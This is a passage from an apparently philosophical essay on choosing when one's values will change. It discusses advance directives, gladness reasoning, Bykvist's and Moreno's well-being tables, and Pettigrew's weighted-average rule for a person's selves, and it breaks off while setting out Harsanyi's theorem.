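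In *The Lancet Psychiatry* in 2021, Tania Gergel and colleagues analysed survey responses about such directives from 565 people in the United Kingdom who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder. The idea was endorsed by 463 of them (82 per cent), and 89 per cent of these supporters said they favoured it because their thinking became distorted when they were unwell. The respondents had volunteered for an online survey, so the level of support may not be typical. Most supporters thought that illness would stop them from judging well, which is Parfit's exception for clouded judgment, and were not claiming that an earlier self has authority over a later one with different values.

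Aurélie Tinland and colleagues also tested a milder form of planning in a French trial, published in *JAMA Psychiatry* in 2022. The 394 participants had schizophrenia, schizoaffective disorder or bipolar disorder and had recently been in hospital against their will. The researchers randomly assigned about half to prepare a psychiatric advance directive with help from a peer worker, someone who had experienced mental illness. Over the next year, 27.0 per cent of this group had a compulsory admission, compared with 39.9 per cent of the group given usual care. This is good evidence that planning ahead with support can reduce coercion, but the trial didn't test whether doctors should enforce a plan against a patient's later refusal.

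### Advance directives in dementia

Dementia is harder because the earlier self will not return to approve of what others did. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described as one of the happiest people he had known. She enjoyed painting, music and peanut-butter-and-jelly sandwiches. Dworkin asked what her carers should do if, years earlier, she had signed a directive refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness she developed once she had dementia.

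Dworkin thought Margo's directive should be respected. He distinguished experiential interests, such as pleasure and freedom from pain, from critical interests, which concern what makes a life good as a whole. Margo could still enjoy her days, but he assumed she could no longer form a view about her life as a whole. The directive contained the only such view she had ever formed. On his account, autonomy includes the right to settle in advance what will happen after one loses the capacity to decide.

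The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in the *Hastings Center Report* in 1995 that people who sign directives often know little about dementia and may wrongly expect it to be miserable. They also have no chance to revise their decision in light of the experience. Many people don't think of their lives as stories that need a fitting end. Dresser thought that carers should attend to the patient in front of them, and that the state may protect a contented patient from an earlier choice that would now harm her.

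Much depends on whether the patient can still value things. Viganò's right to an open present belongs to a self with its own principles of action, and Margo may no longer have any. But the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska argued in 1999 that many people in the earlier and middle stages of Alzheimer's disease can still value things, even if they need help to act on those values. If she is right, Dworkin's argument applies to fewer patients than he supposed. For a patient who has lost this capacity, Dresser's case rests on present comfort and pleasure, not on a conflict between two sets of values.

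In 2016 a doctor in the Netherlands ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced dementia who had earlier made a written request for euthanasia. The doctor put a sedative in her coffee, and relatives held her when she moved during the procedure. In April 2020 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that doctors may act on such a request even when dementia has left the patient unable to confirm it. They must still meet the other legal conditions, including that the patient is suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement, and the patient's later behaviour can be a reason not to proceed. The ruling gives an earlier self considerable authority over a later one who is suffering, but it would not permit euthanasia for someone as contented as Margo.

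## Letting later selves decide

Aneri may spend a few weeks choosing a job and then thirty years doing it. The self who does the job seems to have more at stake than the self who chooses it. This is the main attraction of the future-self rule, which requires choosing by later values.

The rule is easiest to apply when a person's values will change in the same way whatever they do. Fernando will come to prefer his children to charity whether or not he signs the pension agreement, so under this rule he shouldn't sign it.

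The rule as it stands does not settle which job Aneri should take. Whichever she takes, her later self would endorse the choice, by 10 to 1 in the police and by 5 to 3 in conservation, so which later self she should consult depends on the choice she is trying to make. The philosophers Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden call such choices self-reinforcing.

To decide, she needs a further rule for comparing the two later selves. One rule is to choose the life that the self who lived it would rate more highly. This favours the police, by 10 to 5, but the rule doesn't come from either later self's preferences. The conservation officer would still prefer conservation, and needn't see the police officer's 10 as a reason to have chosen differently. The rule therefore needs its own defence, and it assumes that both selves rate their lives on the same scale.

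Each path also contains many later selves. Aneri might love police work at thirty-five, hate it at fifty and remember it fondly at seventy. *Identity, ethics and behavioural welfare economics* (Mitrouchev and Buonomo, 2023) considers several ways of deciding which self has authority and finds them all arbitrary. One could follow the majority of selves, but the majority might be short-sighted. One could follow the selves from a mature period, say thirty to forty, but some people understand their lives best at twenty-four and others at sixty-seven. The paper also quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who points out that what people do on impulse may be among the best experiences of their lives, even if they would have chosen otherwise beforehand and regret it afterwards. If the self who looks back always decided, such an experience would count as a mistake.

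### "I'll be glad I did it"

In everyday life, people often apply the future-self rule by asking what they will be glad to have done. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes choosing between an evening's work on a philosophy paper and a trip to the cinema. She knew that if she worked, she would be glad the next day, and concluded that she should work. This seems sensible. Being glad, in her sense, is a preference, not a feeling: the person prefers what they did to what they would otherwise have done. Spelled out, the reasoning has four steps:

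1. In the future I will prefer to have made choice C, and this preference will be reasonable and will not rest on misleading evidence.
2. If a person reasonably expects to have a reasonable preference later, when she will be no worse informed and no worse at judging what is valuable, she should have that preference now.
3. So I should now prefer to make choice C.
4. So I should make choice C.

The first step excludes some easy counterexamples, such as a drug that would make someone delighted with terrible decisions. Harman attacks the second step, which she calls Reflection for Desires because it resembles van Fraassen's principle for beliefs. She also notes that the argument can justify only a choice the person has already settled on, because otherwise they cannot predict what they will prefer.

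Deborah, another of Pettigrew's characters, shows how badly the reasoning can go wrong. She has decided to have a baby and can try to conceive now or in three months. She has a virus, and a child conceived while she carries it would very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. Waiting would remove that risk, and she now strongly prefers to wait. But if she conceives now, she will love the child she has, and will prefer having had that child to having had any other, including the healthy one she could have conceived later. She can foresee all of this. The four steps above imply that she should conceive now, which is plainly bad advice.

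Harman discusses a similar case, in which a girl of fourteen considers having a baby. If she has one, she will be glad she did, and Harman argues that this will be reasonable even if she recognises that her life would have gone better had she waited. Her preference will come from love for a particular person. Before conception she has no such person to love, so the same preference would be unreasonable. What a person can reasonably prefer changes with whom they love and what those people have become, whereas beliefs always aim at the truth.

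A person's own character can matter in the same way. Someone who dislikes authority might join the army reserves in peacetime, become tougher and more respectful of authority, and come to value these changes. This is close to Aneri's situation. Harman thinks "I'll be glad I joined, so I should join" has the same fault here, though she admits it may look like good reasoning.

A quicker objection to gladness reasoning is that Deborah will also be glad if she waits, so the same reasoning implies both that she should conceive now and that she shouldn't. A defender could instead conclude only that either choice is reasonable. Harman rejects this too, because conceiving now would not be reasonable for the fourteen-year-old, and presumably not for Deborah either.

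The defender might instead say that a person should choose whatever they would be *more* glad to have done. Harman answers with the case of Mary, who has four children and can only just manage her family and career. A fifth child would leave all of them considerably worse off. But once the child was born, Mary would find the thought of its not existing unbearable. If she stopped at four, she would feel only mild approval of a prudent choice. She would therefore be much more glad to have had the fifth child, yet she shouldn't have it.

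A person can be very glad of a choice without rating her life highly. Suppose that if Mary has a fifth child, she would rate her life at 4 and a life without that child at −20. If she stops at four, she would rate her life at 7 and a life with a fifth child at 3. She would favour the path she took by 24 points if she has the fifth child and by only 4 if she doesn't. But comparing her ratings of the lives she would actually lead favours stopping at four, by 7 to 4. Comparing satisfaction, as Aneri did, therefore avoids this objection.

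Deborah's case is harder for the future-self rule. Pettigrew supposes that she would value her child equally whichever one she had. If she would rate either child 9, her later satisfaction would be the same either way, and the rule would let her toss a coin. Pettigrew thinks she should wait because her present self prefers to, but the rule gives that preference no weight. If she would bond even slightly more strongly with the sick child, the rule implies that she should conceive now.

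A defender could answer that Deborah has moral reasons to wait, which don't depend on what she prefers. This has some force, since few people judge the case only by what would suit Deborah. But Pettigrew also has an example that affects nobody else. You are choosing between a spy thriller and a romantic novel. You have read both, and you know that whichever you choose, you will get so caught up in it that you will be equally pleased to have read it. Right now you strongly prefer the romance. It would be odd to say that this preference doesn't matter. The example suggests that present values should at least break ties, but not how much they should count against a later self who would be better satisfied.

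Gladness reasoning also fails when a person has no present preference. In another of Pettigrew's examples, you are currently indifferent between reading a bleak book and a frothy one. The bleak book would lower your mood, so after reading it you might rate having read it at 2 and having read the frothy one at 1. After the frothy book, you might rate having read it at 9 and having read the bleak one at 6. You would be glad of either choice, but you should read the frothy book, because you would rate it at 9 after reading it, and the bleak one at only 2 after reading that. When you ask whether you will be glad, you compare 2 with 1, or 9 with 6, and the second number in each pair is your rating of the book you didn't read.

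A stricter version of the reasoning applies only if the person will be glad of one choice and would regret the other. It doesn't apply to Deborah or Aneri, who would be glad either way, so their cases don't refute it. Harman leaves open whether it has counterexamples. Pettigrew rejects it because a person's preferences at the time of choosing might outweigh their later ones.

Pettigrew concludes that gladness reasoning is always deeply mistaken, even about whether to go for a run, while Harman thinks that her reasoning about the cinema was good. They disagree less than they seem to, because Harman treats later gladness as evidence about what to do, not as proof. In ordinary cases, she argues, a person will be glad they worked because working was better. The evidence can mislead when the gladness comes from love, or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become.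 Harman's defence is convincing for an evening's work, but it is little help to Aneri, whose gladness would come from values the police had given her. Pettigrew explains elsewhere that the same difficulty arises when governments justify nudges by people's later approval.

### Choices a person will regret either way

Cheragh has had a great novel in mind for five years. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise so much that the book no longer meets them, and she will wish she had never bothered. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay as they are, and she will wish she had written it, knowing that it would have met them. She will regret either choice, so expected regret cannot help her decide. Hare and Hedden call choices like hers self-frustrating.

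Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, considers a person who will prefer being unmarried if they marry and being married if they don't. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, explains that marriage would give this person perfectionist ideas that their own marriage couldn't live up to, but if they stayed single they would accept less exacting requirements. In both papers, he answers that how a person feels about a life while leading it counts, and that how they would have felt about a life they never led is irrelevant.

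Bykvist uses numbers like these to represent such a case:

| | View of the married life | View of the single life |
|---|---|---|
| If married | −2 | 0 |
| If single | 8 | 6 |

A positive number means that the person favours a life, a negative number that they disfavour it, and 0 that they are indifferent, whereas the zero on an ordinary utility scale has no such meaning. The person will regret either choice. If they marry, they will rate marriage at −2 and single life at 0, and if they stay single, they will rate single life at 6 and marriage at 8. But if they consider only how they would feel about each life while leading it, they compare −2 with 6 and stay single. They will still think that marriage would have been better, but only because they will never have the standards that marriage would have given them.

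This comparison is easier to make than Aneri's. The person would dislike one life and like the other, so nobody has to measure how strong the two attitudes are. Aneri would like either life, so she has to know that the 10 she would give as a police officer is really more than the 5 she would give as a conservation officer.

Bykvist also shows that two natural ideas about a good life conflict. One is that a life is good for a person if and only if they would favour it while leading it. The other is that if they would prefer one life to another whichever they led, that life is better for them. Suppose we swap the two numbers in the top row of the table. If married, the person would rate married life at 0 and single life at −2. If single, they would still rate married life at 8 and single life at 6. The first idea implies that the single life is good for them and the married life isn't, so the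 married life cannot be better. The second implies that the married life is better, because they would prefer it either way. Bykvist gives up the second idea.

This may seem drastic, because a person should then sometimes choose one option even though they will prefer the other whatever they do. Pettigrew makes it easier to accept with an example. A laboratory canteen offers two menus. The first starts with a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet and love dark chocolate ice cream even more, and ends with the sorbet. The second starts with a pill that makes you hate both, but the chocolate slightly less, and ends with the chocolate. You will prefer chocolate whichever menu you order, but you should clearly order the first. You may wish your sorbet were chocolate without thinking you ordered the wrong menu.

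Cheragh can therefore set her regrets aside. As far as her later selves are concerned, she should compare how she would rate a life with the book by her raised standards to how she would rate a life without it by her current standards.

Bykvist accepts that better information can remove these conflicts when a person wants something only on condition that they will go on wanting it. A bachelor who learned that he would dislike being married, for example, might stop wanting to marry because he would see no point in a marriage he didn't favour. But information may not remove conflicts that involve ideals. Someone who believes that marriage is sacred may want to be married whether or not they will like it. Similarly, Bykvist wants to be honest in the future even if by then he has become dishonest and no longer cares about honesty.

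The honesty example also raises a problem for using Bykvist's principle as a complete guide to choice. Suppose a job would turn an honest person into a contented fraud, who would rate the fraudulent life higher than they would have rated an honest life had they stayed honest. If the only attitudes that count are those the person would have while leading each life, they should take the job. Bykvist's theory concerns prudence, or what is good for the person, so he could say that they have moral reasons to refuse. But many people would also refuse because they don't want to become someone like that, and the principle gives no weight to this present wish.

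### Which self should judge which years

In Bykvist's marriage table, a person's attitudes stay the same throughout each possible life. In real life attitudes change, and people have views about years when their values were or will be different. Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, examines such cases with a kind of table that Bykvist introduced in 2022. In an example from Thomas Nagel, a person who loves adventure when young comes to love quiet when old, and has an adventurous youth and a quiet old age.

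| | View of the adventurous youth | View of the quiet old age |
|---|---|---|
| Young self | 10 | −5 |
| Old self | −3 | 7 |

Moreno compares three theories, distinguished by Bykvist, of how well a person's life went in each period. On the attitude theory, we count everything a self thinks during a period, about that period and the other one, so we add along the rows. On the object theory, we count everything the person ever thinks about a period, so we add down the columns. On the satisfaction theory, we count only each self's view of its own time, which leaves the two numbers on the diagonal.

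| Theory | Youth | Old age |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 10 − 5 = 5 | −3 + 7 = 4 |
| Object | 10 − 3 = 7 | −5 + 7 = 2 |
| Satisfaction | 10 | 7 |

All three theories rank youth above old age. The attitude and object theories give the same whole-life total, 9, because they add the same four numbers in a different order. The diagonal adds up to 17 because it leaves out each self's disapproval of the other's years.

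Bykvist favours the diagonal. As Moreno reports his case, it gives one stable verdict on each period, and it respects the idea that a time can be good for a person only if it appeals to them at that time. It is also the pattern of what AI researchers call a real-time reward, which scores each moment by the person's preferences at that moment. Bykvist adds two counterexamples to the other theories:

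| | Young self's views of youth and old age | Old self's views of youth and old age |
|---|---|---|
| Against the object theory | −2 and −4 | 2 and 4 |
| Against the attitude theory | −2 and 2 | −4 and 4 |

In both cases, the person disliked being young and likes being old, so their life seems clearly to have improved. The diagonal shows this, rising from −2 to 4. But the object theory gives both periods of the first life a score of 0, and the attitude theory does the same for the second life.

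Moreno replies that Bykvist has treated two questions as one. Suppose someone owns a watch and a ring all their life. When young they love the watch and dislike the ring, and when old they feel the reverse. We can ask how well the two objects together suit the person at a given age, and we can ask how good the ring is for them over their whole life. Both questions make sense, and their answers don't conflict. The two are easy to confuse when the objects are periods of life, because a person has views about a period and also has views during it. The attitude theory measures how well off a person is *during* a period, and the object theory measures how good the period is *for* them, but the diagonal measures neither.

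The counterexamples are much less convincing once the questions are separated. In the first, there is no improvement on the object theory, but there is a rise from −6 to 6 on the attitude theory. In the second, the results are reversed. Moreno could give this reply to any example of this kind, because the change between periods on the attitude theory plus the change on the object theory always equals twice the change on the diagonal. If the diagonal goes up, at least one of the others must go up too.

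Moreno also explains why the diagonal seems natural. A young person who loves grapes may know that they will dislike grapes when old. They would enjoy some now, but don't mind whether their old self has any. The two selves don't really disagree, so each can judge its own time. The case is different if the young adventurer hates the thought of ending up in a quiet suburb. That attitude is about something that will actually happen, and Moreno sees no good reason to ignore the attitude just because the event is in the future.

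The case of Chinara, the would-be novelist, supports Moreno here. The diagonal gives her project no value, for the same reason that the rule of satisfying each moment's preferences gives it none. But on the attitude theory, her desire for the finished book counts in favour of the years she spends writing.

Moreno's account is less convincing about how well off the old person is in the second counterexample. The attitude theory assigns them a well-being of exactly 0, because their dislike of the past cancels their enjoyment of the present. Most people would say that someone who enjoys every day of their retirement is doing well, however much they hate having been poor as a child. Moreno answers that people seldom regret past hardship as strongly as they disliked it at the time, so perhaps we find it hard to imagine someone whose attitudes match the numbers in the case.

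The distinction between attitudes to real and to merely possible events also limits how far Bykvist's principle can help Aneri. If she joins the police, she will never become the conservation officer who would have rated the police life at 3, so she can ignore that rating. She can also ignore the police officer's rating of 1 for the conservation life, because she will never lead it. But her present self does exist, and it also gives 3 to the police life, which she would actually lead. If Aneri compares only her later selves' ratings of 10 and 5, she leaves out her present self's 3. Bykvist's reason for ignoring attitudes to lives she never leads doesn't justify leaving it out.

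## The weighted average of selves

Aneri can take into account both her present self's utility of 3 for the police life and her later self's 10 by averaging them. Pettigrew takes this idea from the theory of group judgments. Climate scientists who disagree about sea-level rise can pool their estimates into one forecast, and citizens who want different governments can elect one. His aggregate rule pools the utilities of a person's selves in much the same way.

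### How to apply the rule

In ordinary decision theory, a state describes how things are in the world, such as whether it rains. Under the aggregate rule, a state also includes what the person values at each time. For Aneri, joining the police and coming to love conformity is one state, and joining without changing is another, even if the job is the same in both.

Within each state, she takes the utility that each of her selves gives to the outcome, multiplies it by that self's weight, and adds up the results. This gives the state's aggregate utility. She then multiplies each state's aggregate utility by her present credence that the state will come about if she takes the option, and adds up again:

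score of option *a* = Σ over states *s* of (present credence in *s*, supposing *a*) × (aggregate utility of *a* in *s*)

aggregate utility of *a* in *s* = Σ over selves *i* of (weight of *i* in *s*) × (utility of *a* in *s* for *i*)

She should choose the option with the highest score. The weights add up to 1 within each state but can differ between states. The utilities must all be on the same scale.

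Suppose Aneri is certain that police work would change her and gives her past self no weight. If her present self has weight *a*, her later self has weight 1 − *a*. The police life then scores 3*a* + 10(1 − *a*), or 10 − 7*a*. The conservation life scores 5 whatever the weights, because all her selves give it 5 if she takes that job. She should join the police if 10 − 7*a* is more than 5, or equivalently if *a* is less than 5/7 (about 0.71). If she weights her present and later selves equally, the police life scores 6.5 and the conservation life scores 5.

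If her past self also has some weight, it would side with her present self, since both rate the police life at 3 and the conservation life at 5. She should therefore join the police whenever her later self has more than 2/7 of the total weight.

If she is unsure whether police work would change her, her credences matter too. If she again weights her present and later selves equally, the police life has an aggregate utility of 6.5 if she changes and 3 if she doesn't. If her credence that she will change is 0.8, the police life scores 0.8 × 6.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 5.8, and she should join. If her credence is only 0.5, it scores 4.75, and she should choose conservation. In general, she should join if her credence that she will change, multiplied by her later self's weight, is more than 2/7.

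The present-self rule is the weighted average with all the weight on the present self. If all the weight is on the later self, the average becomes the version of the future-self rule on which Aneri compares 10 with 5. Like Bykvist's principle, the weighted average ignores the police officer's rating of 1 for conservation, because no state contains both that officer and a conservation career.

The rule cannot recommend a job until Aneri has chosen her weights. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that the rule therefore gives little practical guidance, because Fernando could justify either signing or not signing his pension agreement by picking suitable weights. This is a fair complaint about the formula alone, but the formula still shows Aneri that she has to decide whether her later self deserves more than 2/7 of the total weight.

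### Why the rule uses only present beliefs

Aneri averages her selves' utilities but uses only her present credences. This is because all her selves are trying to form true beliefs about the same world, while their values have no such common aim.

Averaging credences would also give bad results. Suppose that at eighteen Aneri was 90 per cent sure that police officers choose their own shifts, and that she has since read the contract, which says they don't. If she averaged in her younger self's credence, she would discard what she learned from the contract. And she shouldn't average in later beliefs she expects to be unreliable, like those of the woman who had eaten magic mushrooms. As Burri puts Pettigrew's point, other selves' credences are relevant, but reasonable present credences already take them into account.

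Present utilities don't incorporate later ones in this way. Aneri can be certain that she would love police work and still not want to do it. An objectivist would treat her later values as evidence too, so the aggregate rule is for people who reject objectivism.

### Rankings, expected utilities or utilities

Pettigrew considers three things that a person might combine: their selves' rankings of the options, the selves' expected utilities, or the credences and utilities used to calculate those expected utilities.

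Combining rankings runs into a famous theorem. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow set out three conditions that a reasonable method should meet:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group prefers it too. This is a form of the Pareto condition.
- No single member's ranking always becomes the group's ranking.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how the members rank those two.

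Arrow proved that if there are at least three options, no method that works for every possible set of rankings can meet all three conditions. For a person with changing values, the present-self rule breaks the ban on dictators, because the present self always gets its way. Pettigrew thinks Aneri needs to weigh her present values against her later ones, and she can't do that if either self is a dictator.

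Pettigrew is more willing to give up the condition about pairs of options. The Borda count violates this condition by giving each member's favourite of five careers five points, the next four, and so on. The gap between two careers in someone's ranking gives a rough idea of how strongly they prefer one to the other. When the method is used in elections, people usually worry that voters will lie about their rankings to help their favourite. Selves can't lie, because the method uses their real preferences, but the present self might be able to get a similar result by changing its preferences. In one of Pettigrew's examples, a person's present self ranks police work first and librarianship second, while both possible later selves prefer librarianship to police work. The Borda count favours librarianship. If the present self could learn to loathe books, librarianship would fall to the bottom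 of its ranking and police work would win. Pettigrew doubts that people can control their preferences this well.

The Borda count shares a more basic fault with every method that uses only rankings. In the table below, adapted from Pettigrew's figures, two people each have three selves and must choose between options A and B.

| | Self 1 | Self 2 | Self 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person, option A | 10 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
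| First person, option B | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Second person, option A | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Second person, option B | 4 | 10 | 4 | 6 |

For both people, selves 1 and 3 prefer A and self 2 prefers B. Any method that uses only rankings must therefore recommend the same option to both. But the second person's self 2 cares far more about the choice than the other two do, and B has the higher average utility for that person.

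### Two people who agree for opposite reasons

It seems natural, then, to average the selves' expected utilities. Economists call this *ex ante* aggregation. In *ex post* aggregation, one combines the selves' credences and utilities separately, then calculates an expected utility from the results. Mongin and Pivato (2018) call people's preferences ex ante before uncertainty is resolved and ex post afterwards.

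The two methods can lead to opposite choices. In one of Pettigrew's examples, Maura and Noni are deciding whether to see a film called *Washington* or stay at home, which they both value at 0. They don't know whether the film is a biopic of the president or a political drama set in the city.

| | Credence in a biopic | Utility of a biopic | Utility of a drama | Expected utility of going |
|---|---|---|---|---|
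| Maura | 0.75 | 3 | −5 | 1 |
| Noni | 0.25 | −5 | 3 | 1 |

If they average their expected utilities, going scores 1 and they should go. If they average their utilities first, a biopic scores (3 − 5)/2 = −1 and a drama also scores −1, so they should stay at home whatever credences they settle on. Staying at home violates the Pareto condition, because each of them would rather go.

Pettigrew nevertheless prefers the ex post method. Maura wants to go because she expects a biopic, and Noni because she expects a drama, so one of them will have a miserable evening. They agree to go only because they disagree about both the film and what makes a good one. Pivato calls this kind of agreement "spurious unanimity".

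Pettigrew makes the same point about beliefs with a story about two historians in different archives. A controversial theory is certainly true if a particular pair of documents exists, one in each archive. Each historian has found one of the documents but thinks it very unlikely that the other historian has found the matching one, so both doubt the theory. Any average of their credences would be low, but their combined evidence proves the theory. He concludes that when we know people's reasons for a judgment, we should combine the reasons rather than the judgments.

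The ex ante method also has a technical problem. In 1995 the economist Philippe Mongin proved that a group which always respects its members' unanimous preferences usually cannot maximise expected utility itself. A group of two can do so only if its members have the same credences or, apart from the choice of scale, the same utilities. Pettigrew rejects the possible objection that a group need not behave like a single rational agent, arguing that the axioms of expected utility theory are conditions for any coherent set of preferences, whoever has them. His argument is particularly strong when the group consists of the selves of one person, who has to act on the result.

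Pettigrew's rule is an ex post method in which the present self supplies all the credences. This makes the conflict with the Pareto condition less common than it is for two people. Mongin and Pivato point out that the ex ante and ex post criteria are compatible if everyone accepts the same probabilities. If Aneri's selves differ only in their values, and her weights are the same in every state, both methods give her the same answer.

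### Hild's objection

The philosopher Matthias Hild found a further problem with ex post aggregation. Suppose Maura and Noni describe their outing as "seeing *Washington*", without mentioning what kind of film it is. Each gives this outcome a utility of 1, which is the average of 3 and −5 weighted by her own credences. The average of their utilities is therefore 1, so they should go. But if they describe the outing as "seeing a biopic" or "seeing a drama", the average is −1 in either case, so they should stay at home. The recommendation changes with the amount of detail in the description, even though each woman's own utilities are consistent throughout.

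In *Stable Aggregation of Preferences* (2001), Hild showed that every ex post rule is unstable in this way, apart from some exceptional cases. If the rule also ranks each pair of options without regard to the others, the group's preference can reverse endlessly as one adds detail. Ex ante rules can avoid the problem, but Mongin's theorem applies to them. In a companion paper, *The Instability of Robust Aggregation*, Hild therefore presents each approach as having a serious defect.

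Pettigrew replies that the right level of detail includes everything that any of a person's past, present or possible future selves cares about. Adding further detail does not change any self's utilities, so it does not change the recommendation. Someone who cares only about pleasure and pain, for example, needs to specify how much of each an outcome contains, but not whether Mozart was taller than five foot four. Maura and Noni care what kind of film it is, so they should use the more detailed description and stay at home.

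This seems right for Maura and Noni. It also fits the reason for preferring the ex post method, since a utility for "seeing *Washington*" is itself a mixture of beliefs and more basic utilities. But Hild describes the splitting of evaluations into beliefs and utilities as "fractal-like", because each utility splits into further beliefs and utilities on closer inspection. Pettigrew's reply works only if this splitting ends. Even if it does, Aneri can hardly list everything that every possible later self might care about. Her description will therefore be incomplete, and because the reversals may continue as she adds detail, she can't be sure that a nearly complete description will give nearly the right answer.

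### How often the problem arises within one life

In the 2018 draft of his book, Pettigrew argues that his own rule often has this problem, and illustrates it with a decision whether to adopt a girl called Sophie. He thinks she is equally likely to be an introvert or an extrovert. Every self would value not adopting at 1. If he adopts her, he will learn more about her character after five years and again after ten, and what he learns will shift his preference between an introverted and an extroverted child.

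At every stage, his utility for "being Sophie's parent" is 2. But his utilities for being the parent of an introvert or an extrovert vary widely, and at some stages they are −10 and 6. If his selves at the three times have equal weight, adopting scores 2 when he ignores her character and, according to the draft, 0 when he considers it. So he should adopt if the outcome is described only as "being Sophie's parent", but not if the description includes her character.

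The figure of 0 is a mistake. The detailed description has eight states, each combining Sophie's character with what he learns at the two later times. In two of them, he becomes certain that she is an extrovert when she is an introvert, or the reverse. By the credences in the example, these states have probability 0, but the draft gives each of them a probability of 1/6. The correct probabilities give the following result:

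| States | Total probability | Aggregate utility |
|---|---|---|
| He ends up certain of her character, and is right | 2/3 | 10/3 |
| He ends up certain of her character, and is wrong | 0 | −8/3 |
| He is still unsure after ten years | 1/3 | −2/3 |

Adopting therefore scores 2/3 × 10/3 + 1/3 × (−2/3) = 2, the same as before, and there is no reversal.

Other figures would not have produced a reversal, as long as three conditions hold. Each self's weight must be the same in every state, each self's values must depend only on what it has learned by then, and later selves must reach their credences by updating the present ones on new evidence. When a later self rates "being Sophie's parent", it already averages over her possible characters in light of its evidence. If we then average over the evidence it might get, we get the same total as if we had used the detailed ratings from the start. The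 draft's general argument that reversals are widespread shows only that one sufficient condition for agreement often fails. The two descriptions can disagree about particular states and still give the same total.

Reversals can still happen when these conditions fail. Suppose Maura and Noni are the same woman at two ages. Her younger self loved biopics and thought *Washington* was probably one. She now prefers political dramas and has read a review suggesting that the film is a drama. If she gives both selves equal weight, going to the film scores 1 on the simple description and −1 on the detailed one. A past self can cause a reversal because it formed its ratings without the evidence the person has now.

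Weights that vary between states can cause reversals too, and Pettigrew favours giving more weight to selves whose values are closer to the present self's. Aneri's later self would then get less weight if police work changed her than if it didn't. So Pettigrew still needs his reply to Hild, though less often than the draft suggests.

### Whether a person is like a group

All of this treats Aneri as though she were several people who have to agree on a career. The comparison is natural on a view that the philosopher Brian Hedden defended in *Reasons without Persons* (2015). He argued that the requirements of rationality apply to a person at a single moment, or time-slice, and that someone's beliefs about their own attitudes at other times should play the same role in their reasoning as their beliefs about other people's attitudes.

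One of Hedden's reasons is that we shouldn't have to solve puzzles about personal identity to work out what is rational. If a machine destroyed a person's body and built two perfect copies, each with all the original's memories, it would be hard to say which copy, if either, was the original person. But each copy could decide what to believe about tomorrow's weather without knowing the answer. Kowalczyk (2020), in *Persons, Populations, and Value*, uses similar cases to argue that personal identity often doesn't matter morally either, even to whether a sacrifice is worthwhile.

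These arguments make it easier to see a life as made up of separate selves, but harder to say why Aneri should count her own selves and nobody else's. If her later self is like another person to her, she may have no more reason to count its wishes than her neighbour's, and nobody thinks rational choice requires her to include her neighbour's utilities in the average. Pettigrew could answer that her selves are linked by shared memories and similar values. But a close friend may share more of her present values than the police officer she would become. The memories, and the fact that the officer will have to live with her decision, seem better reasons than similar values for including that self.

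Christine Korsgaard objected to this kind of division in 1989, in a reply to Parfit. She argued that a person has only one body to act with, so they have to settle their conflicts and act as one agent. Most of what people do also takes time, and anyone who takes up a career or starts raising a child must already think of themselves as the one who will carry it on. On this view, if Aneri chose the police she would be deciding to become an officer herself, not acting for a future stranger, and what she values later would be partly her own doing. The aggregate rule requires her to predict her later values as if she had no influence over them, and doesn't help her decide whether to resist the change.

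Korsgaard herself compared a person to a state, though. She argued that citizens become a single agent when they adopt a shared way of settling conflicts and planning for the future. A defender of the aggregate rule can accept this and offer the rule as the shared way of settling conflicts. The comparison is imperfect because citizens can debate and amend their constitution, whereas Aneri's present self has to choose the weights alone, for later selves who can't object and may never exist. She therefore has a reason to choose the weights carefully, but not to ignore those selves.

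In *Moral Selves, Basic Persons, and Selfhood as a Narrative*, an interview about her work, the philosopher Marya Schechtman pictures a life's unity differently, comparing a person's identity to a piece of music, whose structure unfolds over time. Pettigrew's rule can take such structure into account, because each self gives a utility to a whole outcome and can care about how the life develops, including whether an early ambition comes to anything. This answers a possible objection that the rule scores a life moment by moment, like judging a sonata by scoring each bar and taking the average.

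The musical comparison is more troublesome when applied to how a person's values change. Suppose Aneri could come to value conformity either by reflecting on what she had seen as an officer or because her superiors bullied her into it. Her later self might give the police life 10 in both cases, but many people would trust the 10 less if it came from bullying. The rule can allow for this if she gives a bullied self less weight, but she would then be relying on a judgment about her history that the utilities don't contain.

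Some philosophers doubt that a life needs much unity. Michael Bratman bases human agency on plans and policies that hold a life together over time, and describes a life without them as "seriously fractured". Elijah Millgram replies that human agency is "segmented", because people specialise in one way of life and later move to another, where different things matter. He calls this serial hyperspecialization and thinks humans adopt it "early and often". If he is right, Aneri could spend ten years in conservation and then twenty in the police, with different values in each, and still be a perfectly good agent. That would support treating her as having several selves, but not averaging them, since she could instead let each self run its own part of her life.

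Adding up utilities is in one respect easier to justify for selves than for citizens. *Separateness of Persons*, an article on utilitarianism.net, explains that most people accept trade-offs within one life, but critics of utilitarianism object to making them between different people. Brink's point about compensation supports this distinction. If Aneri's present self gives up something for her later self, the benefit at least goes to Aneri.

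Pettigrew can't use this defence if he also holds that selves are as separate as citizens, but he doesn't need to hold that. The rule requires only that a person has different values at different times and that no single set automatically determines the decision. Someone who agrees with Korsgaard that Aneri is a single agent throughout can accept both claims, but may still doubt that one agent's past, present and future values combine by simple addition.

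## Arguments for a weighted sum

If all of Aneri's selves should count, she could, for example, add up their utilities, multiply them, or look only at the least satisfied self. The best-known argument for adding comes from welfare economics. *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Harsanyi 1955) argues that under certain conditions a society must rank its options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Harsanyi's theorem applies to Aneri only if those conditions also hold for her selves.

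### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem has three premises:

- Each member's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory.
- The group's preferences satisfy them too.
- The group respects a strong form of the Pareto condition. If every member finds option A at least as good as B, so does the group, and if some member also prefers A, the group prefers A.

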